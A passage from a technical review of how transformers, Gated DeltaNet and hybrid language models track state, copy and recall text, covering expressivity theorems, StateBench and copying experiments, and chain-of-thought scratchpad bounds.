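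Petty and colleagues prove that if a few layers of a network can act as each part, stacking those layers produces the whole automaton. We can therefore place an architecture by which parts its layers can act as. One Gated DeltaNet layer can act as a flip-flop because it can overwrite an entry in its table or leave it alone. One attention layer can do the same by looking up the most recent instruction that set the value, but as the text grows, it needs more precision to distinguish that instruction from a slightly older one. In their construction, a transformer needs eight layers to act as a counter, which first count how often each input value has occurred and then work out the remainders. An automaton with k parts, r of them counters, therefore takes k + 7r layers, or 16 to track three cups through any number of swaps.

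### What each architecture can express

The next table shows the grades for which suitable weights exist at every input length, in one pass over the text with no written intermediate steps. "Hard attention" is an idealised form of attention that gives all its weight to the highest-scoring position, or splits it equally among positions tied for the highest score.

| Architecture | Precision | Grades | Unproved assumption |
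|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, softmax | fixed, or partly fixed | set-once, but not every overwrite problem | none |
| Transformer, softmax | logarithmic | exact class unknown; not every swap problem | TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Transformer, hard attention | logarithmic | exactly set-once, overwrite and self-update | TC0 ≠ NC1, for the upper limit only |
| Gated DeltaNet, β up to 1 | fixed | set-once, overwrite and some self-update problems; the rest open | none |
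| Gated DeltaNet, β up to 2 | fixed | all four | none |

Petty and colleagues' first theorem proves that Gated DeltaNet with β up to 1 can solve every overwrite problem and some self-update problems, including the even-length task that relies on rounding. This contradicts their summary, which describes the network as "limited to aperiodic problems". Nobody knows whether it can solve every self-update problem, but the paper shows that it could in a hybrid model with log-precision attention, if the model had some component for computing remainders.

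### Small models trained on the task

Petty and colleagues trained models with 275 million parameters from scratch on StateBench to compare the theory with what training achieves. The training sequences had 8 to 256 updates, and the test sequences had up to 64,000, or 250 times as many as the longest training sequence. The models had to give the final values without writing any intermediate steps, so the results reflect what a network computes while reading.

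| Model | Set-once and overwrite | Self-update | Swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no position codes | fails just beyond 256 | fails beyond 256 | not fully learned even up to 256 |
| Transformer, rotary position codes | holds to about 2,500 | fails to generalise fully | not fully learned even up to 256 |
| Gated DeltaNet, β up to 1 | perfect to 64,000 | perfect to 64,000 | perfect to 256, then fails |
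| Gated DeltaNet, β up to 2 | perfect to 64,000 | perfect to 64,000 | perfect to 256, holds to about 2,500 |

Hybrids of attention and Gated DeltaNet behaved much like their recurrent layers. They were nearly perfect at all lengths on the three easier grades, and on swaps the versions with β up to 2 stayed accurate at longer lengths.

The trained transformers did worse than transformers can in theory. With log-precision hard attention, a transformer can handle self-updates at any length, but the trained ones did not reliably generalize beyond their training lengths even on set-once sequences, where the answer never changes. The more restricted Gated DeltaNet added modulo 100 over very long sequences, although no theorem guarantees that it can. Its perfect score at 64,000 updates doesn't settle the open question, because it doesn't imply a perfect score at every length.

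Negative eigenvalues helped on swaps, as expected, but the models fell well short of the exact solution that the theory provides, perhaps partly because a trained layer can only approximate β = 2.

### How often a small change matters

Petty and colleagues suggest that the last two grades should be harder to learn because they have higher sensitivity, the share of steps in a sequence at which changing a variable's value could change the final answer. Suppose that in a sequence of 100 lines, line 90 is the last to set x, and it reads x = 7. Earlier changes to x then don't affect the answer. If every line instead adds something to x, a mistake in any line makes the answer wrong.

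In StateBench, the median sensitivity is 0.08 for set-once and overwrite sequences, 0.76 for self-updates and 0.75 for swaps. The number of sensitive steps grows in proportion to sequence length for problems that need counters or other groups, and more slowly for the rest. Within the swap grade, the trained models did worse on more sensitive samples. Sorting the training data from low to high sensitivity made almost no difference, except for a small gain in transformers with rotary position codes.

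Petty and colleagues then measured the sensitivity of real code using CruxEval, a collection of short Python functions with sample inputs and outputs. They traced the lines that each function runs on its sample input. The sensitivities had two peaks, one very low and one very high. The researchers conclude that models need the harder kinds of tracking to understand ordinary code.

That inference is weaker than it looks, because the grades are linked to how sensitivity grows with length, and CruxEval functions are short. A function that strips the spaces from a string and then capitalises it is highly sensitive, because a change at either step can affect the output, but it doesn't count or swap anything. The paper leaves open where such state tracking occurs in natural data and how much it explains the differences between architectures.

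### Models trained on ordinary text

StateBench also measures how well models trained on general text track state. It mainly compares Olmo 3, a transformer, with Olmo Hybrid. Both have seven billion parameters and were trained on the same collection of text. For each item, the models had to choose the correct final state from five candidates, so random guessing gives 20% accuracy.

The transformer and the hybrid both did well on set-once items but reached only about 90% on overwrites, with lower scores on long inputs. On swaps, both scored at chance at every length, as did all the smaller models tested. The hybrid's recurrent layers can in principle track a sequence of swaps of any length, but training on ordinary text did not teach it how. Lack of depth does not explain the transformer's failure on short items, since 32 layers are enough to track 64 rearrangements of five cups.

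Olmo Hybrid's internal activations contain enough information to identify each update, and the missing step is combining the updates. In *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, Lee (2026) trained a small classifier to recognise each update from these activations, without changing the model's weights. Ordinary software then applied the updates in order, and this system got the exact final state in 1,151 of 1,152 items across two StateBench formats.

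Wording had a large effect. Petty and colleagues wrote every sequence in six formats, including program code, instructions for filling in a spreadsheet, people moving between rooms, and "magic numbers" hidden in unrelated text, as in RULER, a well-known test of recall. Small models were almost perfect on set-once items in the RULER style and close to chance when the same items were about spreadsheet cells. The 7B models also handled long inputs better in the RULER style. The main results give each model's best score across the six formats, so they overstate how well it would do with other wordings.

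Lee found the same problem with his classifier. A version for a smaller model, trained on two formats, got no final states right on spreadsheet items, a format it had not seen in training. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports a related effect in ChatGPT. ChatGPT's tracking got worse with more steps because it kept earlier errors and changed values that the instructions had left alone. Correct updates fell more sharply when the instructions were counterintuitive and the model could not rely on familiar patterns.

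### The frontier models

Petty and colleagues also tested four commercial models released in September 2026: Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. These models had to write out the final state themselves. All four did well on set-once and overwrite items. On self-updates and swaps, their accuracy fell to chance once the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

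The paper and its appendices do not report whether the models could write intermediate steps, how much they could write, or whether they could run code. The paper calls them reasoning models, which suggests they did write steps. If so, the theorems about a single pass do not apply to the failure. Even without written steps, the theorems would not explain the scores on self-updates, since some transformers can solve those in one pass at any length.

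Lee ran a similar test and did report the conditions. He used the StateBench prompt and scoring program but drew new items from the public data. The models could write up to 16,384 tokens, including their reasoning. He repeated some tests with four times that limit and the reasoning effort set to high, and also tested the models with a tool for running code. Each number below is out of 30 items, which were about 32,000 tokens long for Opus and Sol and 16,000 for Luna.

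| Model and grade | Correct | Cut off at the limit | Correct with larger limit | Correct with code tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, self-update | 17 | 13 | not tested | 30 |
| Opus 5.5, swap | 4 | 24 | not tested | 30 |
| GPT-6 Sol, self-update | 1 | 2 | 4 | 25 |
| GPT-6 Sol, swap | 0 | 4 | 1 | 27 |
| GPT-6 Luna, self-update | 1 | 2 | 2 | 25 |
| GPT-6 Luna, swap | 2 | 0 | 2 | 24 |

Opus gave the correct answer on every self-update item it finished, so its score mainly reflects the output limit. It finished too few swap items to say much about its accuracy on them. Sol and Luna usually finished but gave wrong answers, and a higher output limit barely helped them. Their failure is therefore not just an effect of the limit, but it occurred in the loop that generates text rather than in a single pass.

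With the code tool, all three models solved most of the items. When Lee asked them only to list the updates and had ordinary software apply them, the answers were correct on 29 or 30 of the 30 items in every row of the table. Lee works for a company and was testing his own method, and 30 items per condition is a small sample. But the gap between 1 correct answer and 30 is far too large to be chance.

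### Other tests from 2026

Some models did much better on another task in the same paper. Lee wrote documents in which five people repeatedly swap rooms, which is the five-cup problem in plain sentences. With 1,000 swaps and no tools, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each got all five documents right by reasoning in writing, while GPT-6 Luna and three other models got none. Opus used about 25 tokens per swap, so 16,384 tokens would cover only about 660 swaps. A failure caused by an output limit can therefore easily be mistaken for an inability to track the swaps.

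Without written reasoning, state tracking can fail almost immediately. Qwen3.8-27B, an openly available model, combined two rearrangements of five items correctly in 3 of 100 cases. When it wrote intermediate steps, it got 96 right. Its usual mistake was to give the latest rearrangement as the new state instead of applying it to the old state.

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* offers a possible explanation. It reports that models gather the relevant information at the last token, once the question is clear, rather than building up a state step by step as they read. This works well for set-once and overwrite problems, where the answer is in one line of the text, but swaps and self-updates require combining many lines.

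*LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between looking up facts and tracking changes. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and three other commercial models on inputs of 512,000 tokens. The models were nearly perfect at finding facts in the text, but when they had to track balls under cups, piles of coins or orders in a market, they often did no better than simple guesses. The cup task has 100 tables with five cups each, and the question is about one table, so about 99 of every 100 swaps are irrelevant.

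Yen and colleagues told the models not to use code and gave them about 16,000 tokens for reasoning. Many models tried to write out every swap and ran out of tokens, including one Qwen model that had reached swap 817. In a separate test of open models on shorter inputs, raising the budget from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens did not further improve overall results.

A much larger token budget is not always enough either. *When Context Changes* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on long logs of operations that rearranged the contents of numbered slots, mixed with test runs and cancelled operations that changed nothing. The model had no tools but could write up to 128,000 tokens. It correctly named a slot's current occupant in 18 of 40 cases, named an earlier occupant in 13, and reached the limit without answering in the other nine. It did far better when it was given a snapshot of the current state.

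Short histories can cause similar errors in agents. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) gave two Qwen models a small file system in which some files were locked. The agent had to archive the unlocked log files and leave the locked ones alone. Up to three times per episode, it was told that a file's lock had been switched, but not whether the file was now locked. Each switch is a self-update, like the lamp's. When Qwen3-8B had to act without reasoning first, 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file targeted a locked one. When it wrote out its reasoning before each action, the rate was between 1.4% and 2.3%. For Qwen3.5-9B, which mixes attention with linear recurrent layers, the rate fell from 15.2% to between 3.4% and 4.8%, so its recurrent layers did not remove the need to write the steps down.

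## Copying and recall: where a fixed-size state loses

Parity, shuffled cups and locked files all have a short current state, so a recurrent network can store that state and discard the rest of the input. To repeat a text word for word, the network has to keep all of it, and a long enough text won't fit in a fixed-size state. A transformer can look back at the text in its cache.

### Counting the states

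Suppose a recurrent network has a state of 10 bits. It reads a string of 12 bits, then a marker that signals the start of copying. After the marker it receives only its own output, so its state just after reading the marker determines everything it writes. That state can take 2¹⁰ = 1,024 values, so the network can write at most 1,024 different outputs. But there are 2¹² = 4,096 possible strings, so it copies at most a quarter of them correctly.

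A network with a state of b bits can copy at most 2ᵇ of the 2ᴸ possible strings of L bits, so each extra bit in the string halves the maximum fraction it can copy. In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) proved more generally that with D possible tokens, the fraction is at most 2ᵇ/Dᴸ. The proof holds for any weights and any update rule, linear or not, and does not rely on an unproven conjecture. Unlike the limits on transformers, it also holds when the network generates text by feeding each output token back in. It does not cover a deployed system that gives the network the input text again.

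A state of realistic size reaches this limit only on long inputs. For example, a thousand 32-bit numbers have enough bits to store about 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000.

### How a transformer copies

A transformer's cache grows with the text, so the counting argument does not apply to it, but the transformer still has to find the right place to copy from. Suppose the input is b a d a c a b and the model has written b a d a so far. The letter "a" occurs three times in the input, followed by d, c and b, so the last letter alone does not determine the next one. The last two letters, "d a", occur together only once, and c follows them.

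Jelassi and colleagues construct a two-layer transformer that works this way. At each position, the first layer collects the n tokens just before it. The second layer finds the position where these match the last n tokens of the copy and outputs the token there.

The method can fail only if some sequence of n tokens occurs twice. In a random string of L tokens drawn from an alphabet of D, this happens with probability less than L²/Dⁿ. For 300 random letters, the bound is about 20% with n = 4 and 0.8% with n = 5. The network's width therefore needs to grow only with the logarithm of the text's length, although its cache grows in proportion to the length.

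### The copying experiments

Jelassi and colleagues trained transformers and Mamba models with about 160 million parameters to copy random strings of letters. They also trained a 40-million-parameter LSTM, the largest they could get to work. On strings of up to 300 letters, the transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as Mamba to learn the task, and the LSTM never learned it.

In a second experiment, they trained the models on strings of up to 50 letters until all copied perfectly. On longer strings, the accuracy of Mamba and the LSTM dropped to zero almost immediately. The transformers declined more slowly, and one that used the position codes from the construction was almost perfect at 1,000 letters. Fifty random letters contain only 235 bits, so the recurrent models failed on strings far too short to fill their state. They had learned to copy short strings without learning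 a rule that extends to longer ones.

The recurrent models did much better when the question came before the text. In one task, the models had to find a short sequence in a text and output the tokens after it. When the sequence came after the text, the recurrent models did badly on texts longer than those in training. When it came first, they were perfect at every length tested and beat some of the transformers. A network that already has the sequence can ignore the rest of the text as it processes it.

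The gap also appeared in models trained on ordinary text. A Pythia transformer with 410 million parameters was better than a Mamba model with 2.8 billion at finding a number in a phone book of at least 70 entries. Yet the Mamba models were generally slightly better at predicting text than Pythia models of similar size.

### Why written steps do not help

Wen, Dang and Lyu (2024), in *RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)*, proved that a recurrent model can't make up for its small memory by writing intermediate steps. Suppose Anna runs the network over a text of n bits and gives its final state to Ben. Ben asks the network for the bit at position 1, and it may write any number of steps before answering. He then returns to the state Anna gave him and asks for position 2, and so on. If every answer is right, Ben has recovered the whole text from the state, so the state must contain at least n bits.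 The written steps add no information about the text, because the network has to derive them from the same state.

Some tasks that don't look like retrieval have the same problem. One example is deciding whether a graph is a tree. The graph has two hubs, each remaining node links to one of them, and a final link joins two consecutively numbered nodes, k and k + 1. If those two nodes link to different hubs, the graph is a tree; otherwise the final link closes a loop. A recurrent network that reads the hub links before it learns k must remember, for every consecutive pair, whether their hubs match. A transformer of fixed size can solve the problem by writing out a walk through the graph and looking up each link as it needs it.

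Wen and colleagues also found two remedies. One is a search tool that takes a search pattern written by the model and returns the matching part of the text. The other is a single attention layer on top of the recurrent ones. With either, a small linear recurrent network can carry out any algorithm that runs in polynomial time, if it can write enough steps. The search tool has to be flexible, because one that can only return the token after the first match for a given token is nearly useless in a text where every second token is a comma.

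In their experiments, small Mamba models that wrote out their steps got much worse at the tree task as the graphs grew from 16 to 64 nodes. With search they were almost perfect, and with one attention layer they matched transformers. The researchers also tested three models with about 1.3 billion parameters each on 350 questions that all three could answer from two relevant paragraphs. When up to six irrelevant paragraphs were mixed in, Mamba's accuracy fell the most, while a version with four attention layers did much better. The accuracy of all three models stayed stable when the relevant paragraphs always came last, so the problem was retrieval rather than the length of the text.

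These impossibility proofs still hold for purely recurrent models. Since 2024, however, researchers have changed the recurrent layers so that they can now track state. Models that combine these layers with attention can do some tasks that neither can do alone.

### Following a pointer, then fetching

Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, define such a task, which they call state-based recall. The input is a list of bits, five pointers to positions in the list, and a series of swaps between the pointers. The model must give the bit that the first pointer selects at the end. For example, take the list 0 1 1 0 1 0 0 1, with positions numbered from 0:

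| Step | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 5 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Swap a and c | 0 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| Swap c and e | 0 | 5 | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| Swap a and b | 5 | 0 | 3 | 7 | 2 |

Pointer a now selects position 5, so the answer is 0. A model that ignored the swaps would look at position 2 and answer 1. Programs often combine these steps, for instance when they swap variables and then use one of them to read an entry from a list.

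If TC0 and NC1 differ, a log-precision transformer cannot solve the task in one pass for every input length. Suppose the list contains a 1 only at the position that pointer b selects at the start. Then the answer is 1 exactly when b's initial value ends up in a. A transformer that always got this right could follow one of five cups through any series of swaps, which is as hard as any problem in NC1.

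A recurrent network fails for a different reason, and this half of the result does not depend on a conjecture. The network reads the list before the pointers and swaps, so it has to store every bit in case that bit is needed, and a long enough list won't fit in its state. If the list came last, the network could work out the final pointers first and then pick out the right bit while reading the list.

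A hybrid model can solve the task in two ways. Gated DeltaNet layers can track the pointers, and then an attention layer can fetch the bit. Or attention can fetch all five bits first, and then the recurrent layers can swap them. The proof uses hard attention and Gated DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues. Switching once between layer types is enough, and nobody knows whether switching more often would let the model compute more.

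Merrill and colleagues also prove a more general result for models that receive extra blank tokens after the input, where the number of blanks may grow as a fixed power of the input length. A fixed-depth transformer remains in TC0, but a hybrid can solve every problem in NC1. The proof uses Barrington's five-cup programs. The attention layers read the input to determine the rearrangement for each step of the program, and the recurrent layers combine the rearrangements.

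Small trained models largely followed the theory. The table gives the accuracy of recurrent and hybrid models with 128 updates, 128 bits, or both.

| Model | Tracking swaps | Recalling a bit | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, negative eigenvalues | near 100% | 68% | well below the hybrid |
| Hybrid, no negative eigenvalues | 36% | 100% | 57% |
| Hybrid, negative eigenvalues | near 100% | 100% | near 100% |
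| Guessing | 20% | 50% | 50% |

The transformer had near-perfect recall but failed on the other two tasks as they grew longer. The recurrent model had enough storage, since eight 16-bit numbers can hold 128 bits, so its 68% on recall was a failure of learning.

### The seven-billion-parameter comparison

Merrill and colleagues then trained Olmo Hybrid, with 7.0 billion parameters, and compared it with Olmo 3, a transformer with 6.8 billion. Both trained on up to about six trillion tokens. In Olmo 3, three of every four layers use attention that reaches back only 4,096 tokens. Olmo Hybrid replaces these with Gated DeltaNet layers and keeps the fourth, which can search the whole text.

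The hybrid needed 49% fewer training tokens than Olmo 3 to reach the same accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 35% fewer to reach the same prediction error on web text. The next table shows scores after mid-training, a further stage of training on selected data, except for RULER, which the researchers ran after adapting both models to long texts.

| Test | Olmo 3 | Olmo Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
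| Mathematics | 59.8 | 61.2 |
| Code | 32.1 | 32.9 |
| Science multiple choice | 67.3 | 70.9 |
| General question answering | 71.3 | 73.6 |
| MMLU Pro | 36.6 | 43.1 |
| LBPP (programming) | 17.8 | 17.7 |
| RULER (recall), 64,000 tokens | 70.9 | 76.9 |

The paper's headline gain of 14.1 points on RULER partly reflects a different way of adapting the hybrid to long texts. With the same method for both models, the gain is 6 points, and at 4,000 tokens the hybrid scored 3 points lower. The mid-training recipes also differed somewhat, so the final scores are weaker evidence than the efficiency gains in pretraining.

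In a series of smaller models under matched conditions, the hybrid again needed less data. Merrill and colleagues extrapolate from models of up to about a billion parameters and project that a 70-billion-parameter hybrid would need about half as many tokens as a transformer. They hypothesize that an architecture that can express more tasks learns more of them from the same text. The ability to track long series of swaps is unlikely to be the direct cause, since Olmo Hybrid scored no better than chance on the swaps in StateBench.

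### Which large models are hybrids

Several of the largest open models of 2026 combine attention with recurrent layers. In Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Next, three of every four layers are Gated DeltaNet and the fourth is full attention, according to *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026). In the paper's tests, this type of hybrid beat a full-attention transformer on eight of nine benchmarks, though the paper cautions that the comparison does not show which component was responsible. Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, uses Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), a variant of Gated DeltaNet with a separate gate for each row of the state (Kimi, 2026). K3 has 69 KDA layers and 24 attention layers (Raschka, *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*). In its successor, K3.1 Pro, each of those 24 layers reads at most 2,048 earlier positions for each new token, but it can choose them from the whole text.

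The main attraction of recurrent layers is that they save memory. In Olmo 3's configuration, the cache of one full-attention layer takes up 512 MiB at 32,000 tokens and keeps growing with length, while the state of one Gated DeltaNet layer in Olmo Hybrid takes up about 1 MiB at any length. But *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that in the Qwen3.5 models, which use the same three-to-one mix, having only one attention layer in eight gave worse recall, while one in two wasted memory.

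Most of these developers have not adopted the negative eigenvalues that make hard state tracking possible. Merrill and colleagues use them in Olmo Hybrid but note that Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear do not. K3 is a scaled-up Kimi Linear and Qwen3.8-Next follows Qwen3-Next, so they may not use them either, but a developer can change this setting between versions without changing the type of layer.

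*Complex KDA* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) lets KDA's gates range from −1 to 1 and β from 0 to 2, so that a single update can combine two reflections into a rotation. One layer with this change can track the group A5, and the modified version ran at 96–97% of the original speed. In language models with 1.3 billion parameters, however, it performed about the same as ordinary KDA on standard benchmarks, so those benchmarks alone give developers little reason to switch.

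### What an agent can put in a state

An agent that has made 500 purchases can store its remaining budget as a single number. That number is enough to decide whether it can afford the next purchase, but not to tell a customer what it paid for a printer in March. Wen and colleagues' argument shows that an agent that must be able to report any of n independent yes-or-no decisions needs at least n bits of memory, in the model or in a file.

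Agents will seldom reach that limit, since 10,000 such decisions fit into 1,250 bytes. The practical difficulty is that a recurrent layer must select what to keep before it receives the question. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) tested what the recurrent state contributes in hybrid models by having them process a text, then resetting either the cache or the recurrent state before asking a question. It concludes that the models cannot look up information in the recurrent state.

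A cache is also easier to edit than a recurrent state. Software can remove the entries for individual tokens from a cache, but it cannot remove a single token from a recurrent state, which blends all the tokens into one table. *TokenGate* (2026) points out this limit in Qwen3.5.

A complete log has the opposite weakness, because it may contain every change but not the result. Suppose an assistant has swapped the names of five files many times, and a user asks for the first line of the file now called "draft". The assistant must work out which file has that name and then find its text, which is state-based recall. A hybrid model with suitable weights could do both in one pass. A deployed system can instead list the directory and open the file.

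## Writing down intermediate steps: how a feedforward model gains state

A transformer without tools can write out the current file names after every swap, which is much like listing the directory. It can then read the latest list instead of working through the whole history. Researchers call these written steps a chain of thought or a scratchpad.

Let f stand for one forward pass, which turns the text so far into the next token. The loop that generates text is then

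textₜ = textₜ₋₁ followed by f(textₜ₋₁)

This has the form of a recurrent network, with the text as its state. The state grows by one token per step, and the model can still read the old tokens, whereas an LSTM overwrites its state.

### The cups again, with the order written down

Suppose the input lists the same six swaps as before, and the model writes the row's new order after each swap. For simplicity, assume each of the 120 possible orders is a single token.

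| Pass | Latest order in the text | Swap to apply | Order written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A B C D E | 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 | B A C D E | 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
| 3 | B C A D E | 4 and 5 | B C A E D |
| 4 | B C A E D | 1 and 3 | A C B E D |
| 5 | A C B E D | 3 and 4 | A C E B D |
| 6 | A C E B D | 2 and 5 | A D E B C |

In each pass, the model reads the latest order, finds the next swap in the input, and looks up the result in a table of 1,200 entries. The number of layers this takes does not grow with the number of swaps.

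The hard part is finding the right swap. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) does this with fractions, because attention computes averages rather than counts. Before pass 4, the model has written three orders. If it attends equally to those three and to a marker at the start of the text, with value 1 for the marker and 0 for the orders, it gets ¼. At the fourth swap in the input, attending equally to the marker and the three earlier swaps also gives ¼. The model needs an attention score that is highest when two fractions match. It turns each fraction x into the vector (x, 1, −x, −1) and scales it to length 1, using the normalisation step already in transformers. The dot product of two such vectors is exactly 1 if the fractions are equal and smaller otherwise (0.997 for ¼ and ⅓, for example).

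That gap shrinks quickly. Around the thousandth swap, the right score and its neighbour differ by about 5 × 10⁻¹³, which takes about 41 bits to represent. The construction therefore needs log-precision and would fail in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. A model with suitable position codes could find the swap another way.

*Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the gain from writing down intermediate steps as an increase in effective depth. Each written step feeds a result from the top layer back into the bottom layer. In a ten-layer model that writes 1,000 steps, the longest path therefore runs through about 10,000 layers, though the model has only ten sets of weights.

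However, writing tokens gives a model state only if the tokens record what it has computed. A model that writes 1,000 dots also runs 1,000 extra passes, but a dot is the same whatever the model has computed, so the dots carry no results back to the bottom layer. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses this to explain why, in an earlier experiment, prompting a model to write dots worked no better than asking for the answer directly.

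### How much each number of steps adds

Feng and colleagues proved their results for two school exercises. One is to evaluate an arithmetic expression in whole numbers that wrap around at a prime. With the prime 7, a written solution might be

3 × (2 + 4) − 5 = 3 × 6 − 5 = 4 − 5 = 6

One exercise is arithmetic, where each written step carries out one operation and copies the rest. The other is to solve a set of linear equations by eliminating one unknown at a time. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no log-precision transformer of fixed depth and polynomial width can do either exercise at every length without writing steps. With written steps, five layers are enough for the arithmetic and four for the equations. The width stays constant and log-precision is still enough, though the weights may depend on the maximum length. A recurrent network of constant size cannot do either exercise in this format,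 which is consistent with the limit on copying, since every line repeats most of the one before.

They extended the result to dynamic programming, a method that solves a series of subproblems, each from the answers to a few earlier ones. It can find, for example, the shortest series of edits that turns one word into another. In this proof the model writes vectors of numbers rather than ordinary tokens.

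Merrill and Sabharwal asked instead what a given number of steps allows in general, also at log-precision. For an input of n tokens they distinguish three cases:

- With a number of steps proportional to log n, the model can solve only problems that need a logarithmic amount of memory.
- With about n steps, it can run every finite automaton, including the one for five cups.
- With a polynomial number of steps, it can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time.

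The first limit can be tightened, because a model that writes so few steps is still in TC0. So if TC0 and NC1 differ, scratchpads this short don't let the model track five cups through sequences of every length.

The positive results assume hard attention and a slightly generalised form of normalisation. The upper limits hold without either assumption.

For the third case, the model imitates a Turing machine, writing one token for each step the machine takes. The token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction in which it moved. Suppose the machine starts on square 0 and the record so far is:

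1. write 1, move right
2. write 0, move right
3. write 1, move left

The model adds up the moves to find that the machine is on square 1. To find out what is on that square, it looks for the most recent step taken there, which is step 2, and reads a 0. It never stores the whole tape. An agent uses its log in the same way when it works out its bank balance from a list of transactions.

Li and colleagues proved a related result with a constant number of bits per number. Their transformer simulates any Boolean circuit of T gates in T steps by writing the output of one gate at a time. Take a circuit that checks whether exactly one of two bits is 1:

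- gate 1: x₁ OR x₂
- gate 2: x₁ AND x₂
- gate 3: NOT gate 2
- gate 4: gate 1 AND gate 3

On the input 1, 0, the model writes 1, 0, 1, 1. The code for each position contains the type of the next gate and the addresses of its inputs, so attention only has to fetch two bits. An address among n positions takes log n bits, so the width of the network grows with log n.

Each input length therefore needs a different transformer, with its own circuit stored in its position codes. Merrill and Sabharwal's model can use the same weights at every length but needs precision that grows with the length. The table combines the results for models of fixed depth.

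| Written steps | What suitable weights can solve | Bits per number |
|---|---|---|
| none, or about log n | only problems in TC0 | logarithmic |
| about n | every finite automaton | logarithmic, or constant with a separate model for each length |
| polynomial in n | exactly P | logarithmic |
| polynomial in n, separate model for each length | everything that polynomial-size circuits can solve | constant |

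The TC0 limit is proved for models that add exactly and round at the end. Li and colleagues extend it to models that round after every addition, but only for numbers with a fixed decimal point. Nobody knows whether it holds with this rounding for log-precision floating-point numbers, the kind closest to those on actual chips.

### The price of writing

A model that writes one order per swap runs 1,000 passes for 1,000 swaps, and each pass compares the new token with all the earlier ones. Reading the swaps and writing the orders takes about two million comparisons per attention head, while a recurrent network needs 1,000 state updates.

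Errors also accumulate. If the model writes each order correctly with probability 0.999, independently of the others, it gets all 1,000 right only 37% of the time. A wrong order makes later ones wrong, because applying the same swaps to two different rows never makes them the same.

*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for one idealised type of transformer, even a cleverer scratchpad often can't be much shorter. In this type, each attention head gives all its weight to a single position. The proof doesn't rely on any unproven conjecture.

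A head sees one bit at a time, but the position it selects can depend on the whole input. One head can compute the AND of a million bits by selecting a 0 if there is one. So the fact that parity depends on every bit is not enough to prove that such a model must write many steps. The proof therefore fixes some of the input bits so that the heads mostly select those. Suppose the input has a million bits. After we fix 100,000 of them in the right way, each vector in the network depends on only a few of the rest. Say that fixing 50 more bits per written token is then enough to determine the tokens. If the model writes 10,000 tokens, fixing another 500,000 bits determines all of them, and so the answer. But 400,000 bits are still free, and changing any one of them changes the parity, so the model must be wrong on some input. To avoid this, the length of the scratchpad must grow in proportion to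 the input.

The same argument covers every finite automaton. Either a hard-attention transformer needs no written steps at all, or it needs a number proportional to the length of the input. Five cups fall into the second group because they include parity. The paper gives bounds for other tasks too:

| Task | Minimum length of scratchpad | Shortest known |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of N bits | about N | about N |
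| Middle digit of a product of two N-digit binary numbers | about N | about N log N |
| Median of N numbers | about N | about N |
| Is there a path between two nodes, given E links and V nodes? | about E log V | about E log V |

The method for multiplication uses the Fourier transform and is faster than the school method, which takes about N² steps. For parity, dots are nearly useless even in theory, because the number needed grows faster than any fixed power of N.

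Amiri and colleagues trained ordinary transformers on inputs of up to 500 bits to write down only every second running parity, every third, and so on. The models succeeded when writing as few as about one parity in three, so one pass can handle a few updates, and skipping steps shortens the scratchpad only by a constant factor.

These bounds are for the worst case and assume hard attention. A transformer with ordinary attention and log-precision can compute parity in one pass by counting, given suitable weights, so the linear bound doesn't hold for it. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether another formal model of transformers allows much shorter scratchpads that training can also find.

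### A hybrid that needs no scratchpad

A recurrent layer can reduce the number of intermediate steps a model has to write down. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (Steifer, 2026) proves this for a task in which the model reads a string of n bits and then a position. The model must give the bit at that position, flipped if the whole string has an odd number of 1s. For the string 1 0 1 1 and position 2, the bit is 0 and the string has three 1s, so the answer is 1.

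Steifer assumes a fixed number of bits per number and compares three designs:

- A hybrid with one Gated DeltaNet layer and two attention layers answers in one pass, with no written steps. The recurrent layer tracks the parity and attention fetches the bit.
- A model with only attention layers, of fixed depth and logarithmic width, must write a number of steps that grows at least as some fixed power of the input length.
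- A model with only Gated DeltaNet layers needs at least n − 1 bits of state, however many steps it writes.

Unlike the result on state-based recall for Olmo Hybrid, these results don't assume that TC0 and NC1 are different. They also still hold when the model may write a logarithmic number of steps. But the theorem doesn't give the exponent for the attention-only model. If it were 0.1, an input of a million tokens would require only about four steps.

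Because the hybrid's recurrent layer has no negative eigenvalues, Steifer writes every bit of the string twice so that the layer can compute parity. With negative eigenvalues, it would need only one copy of each bit.

### When the context is full

Kolaitis and Sengupta note that transformers with chain of thought are Turing complete if they can write without limit. This claim applies to the loop that generates text, and it assumes that the context can grow without bound. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, numerical precision must also grow with the total number of tokens read and written.

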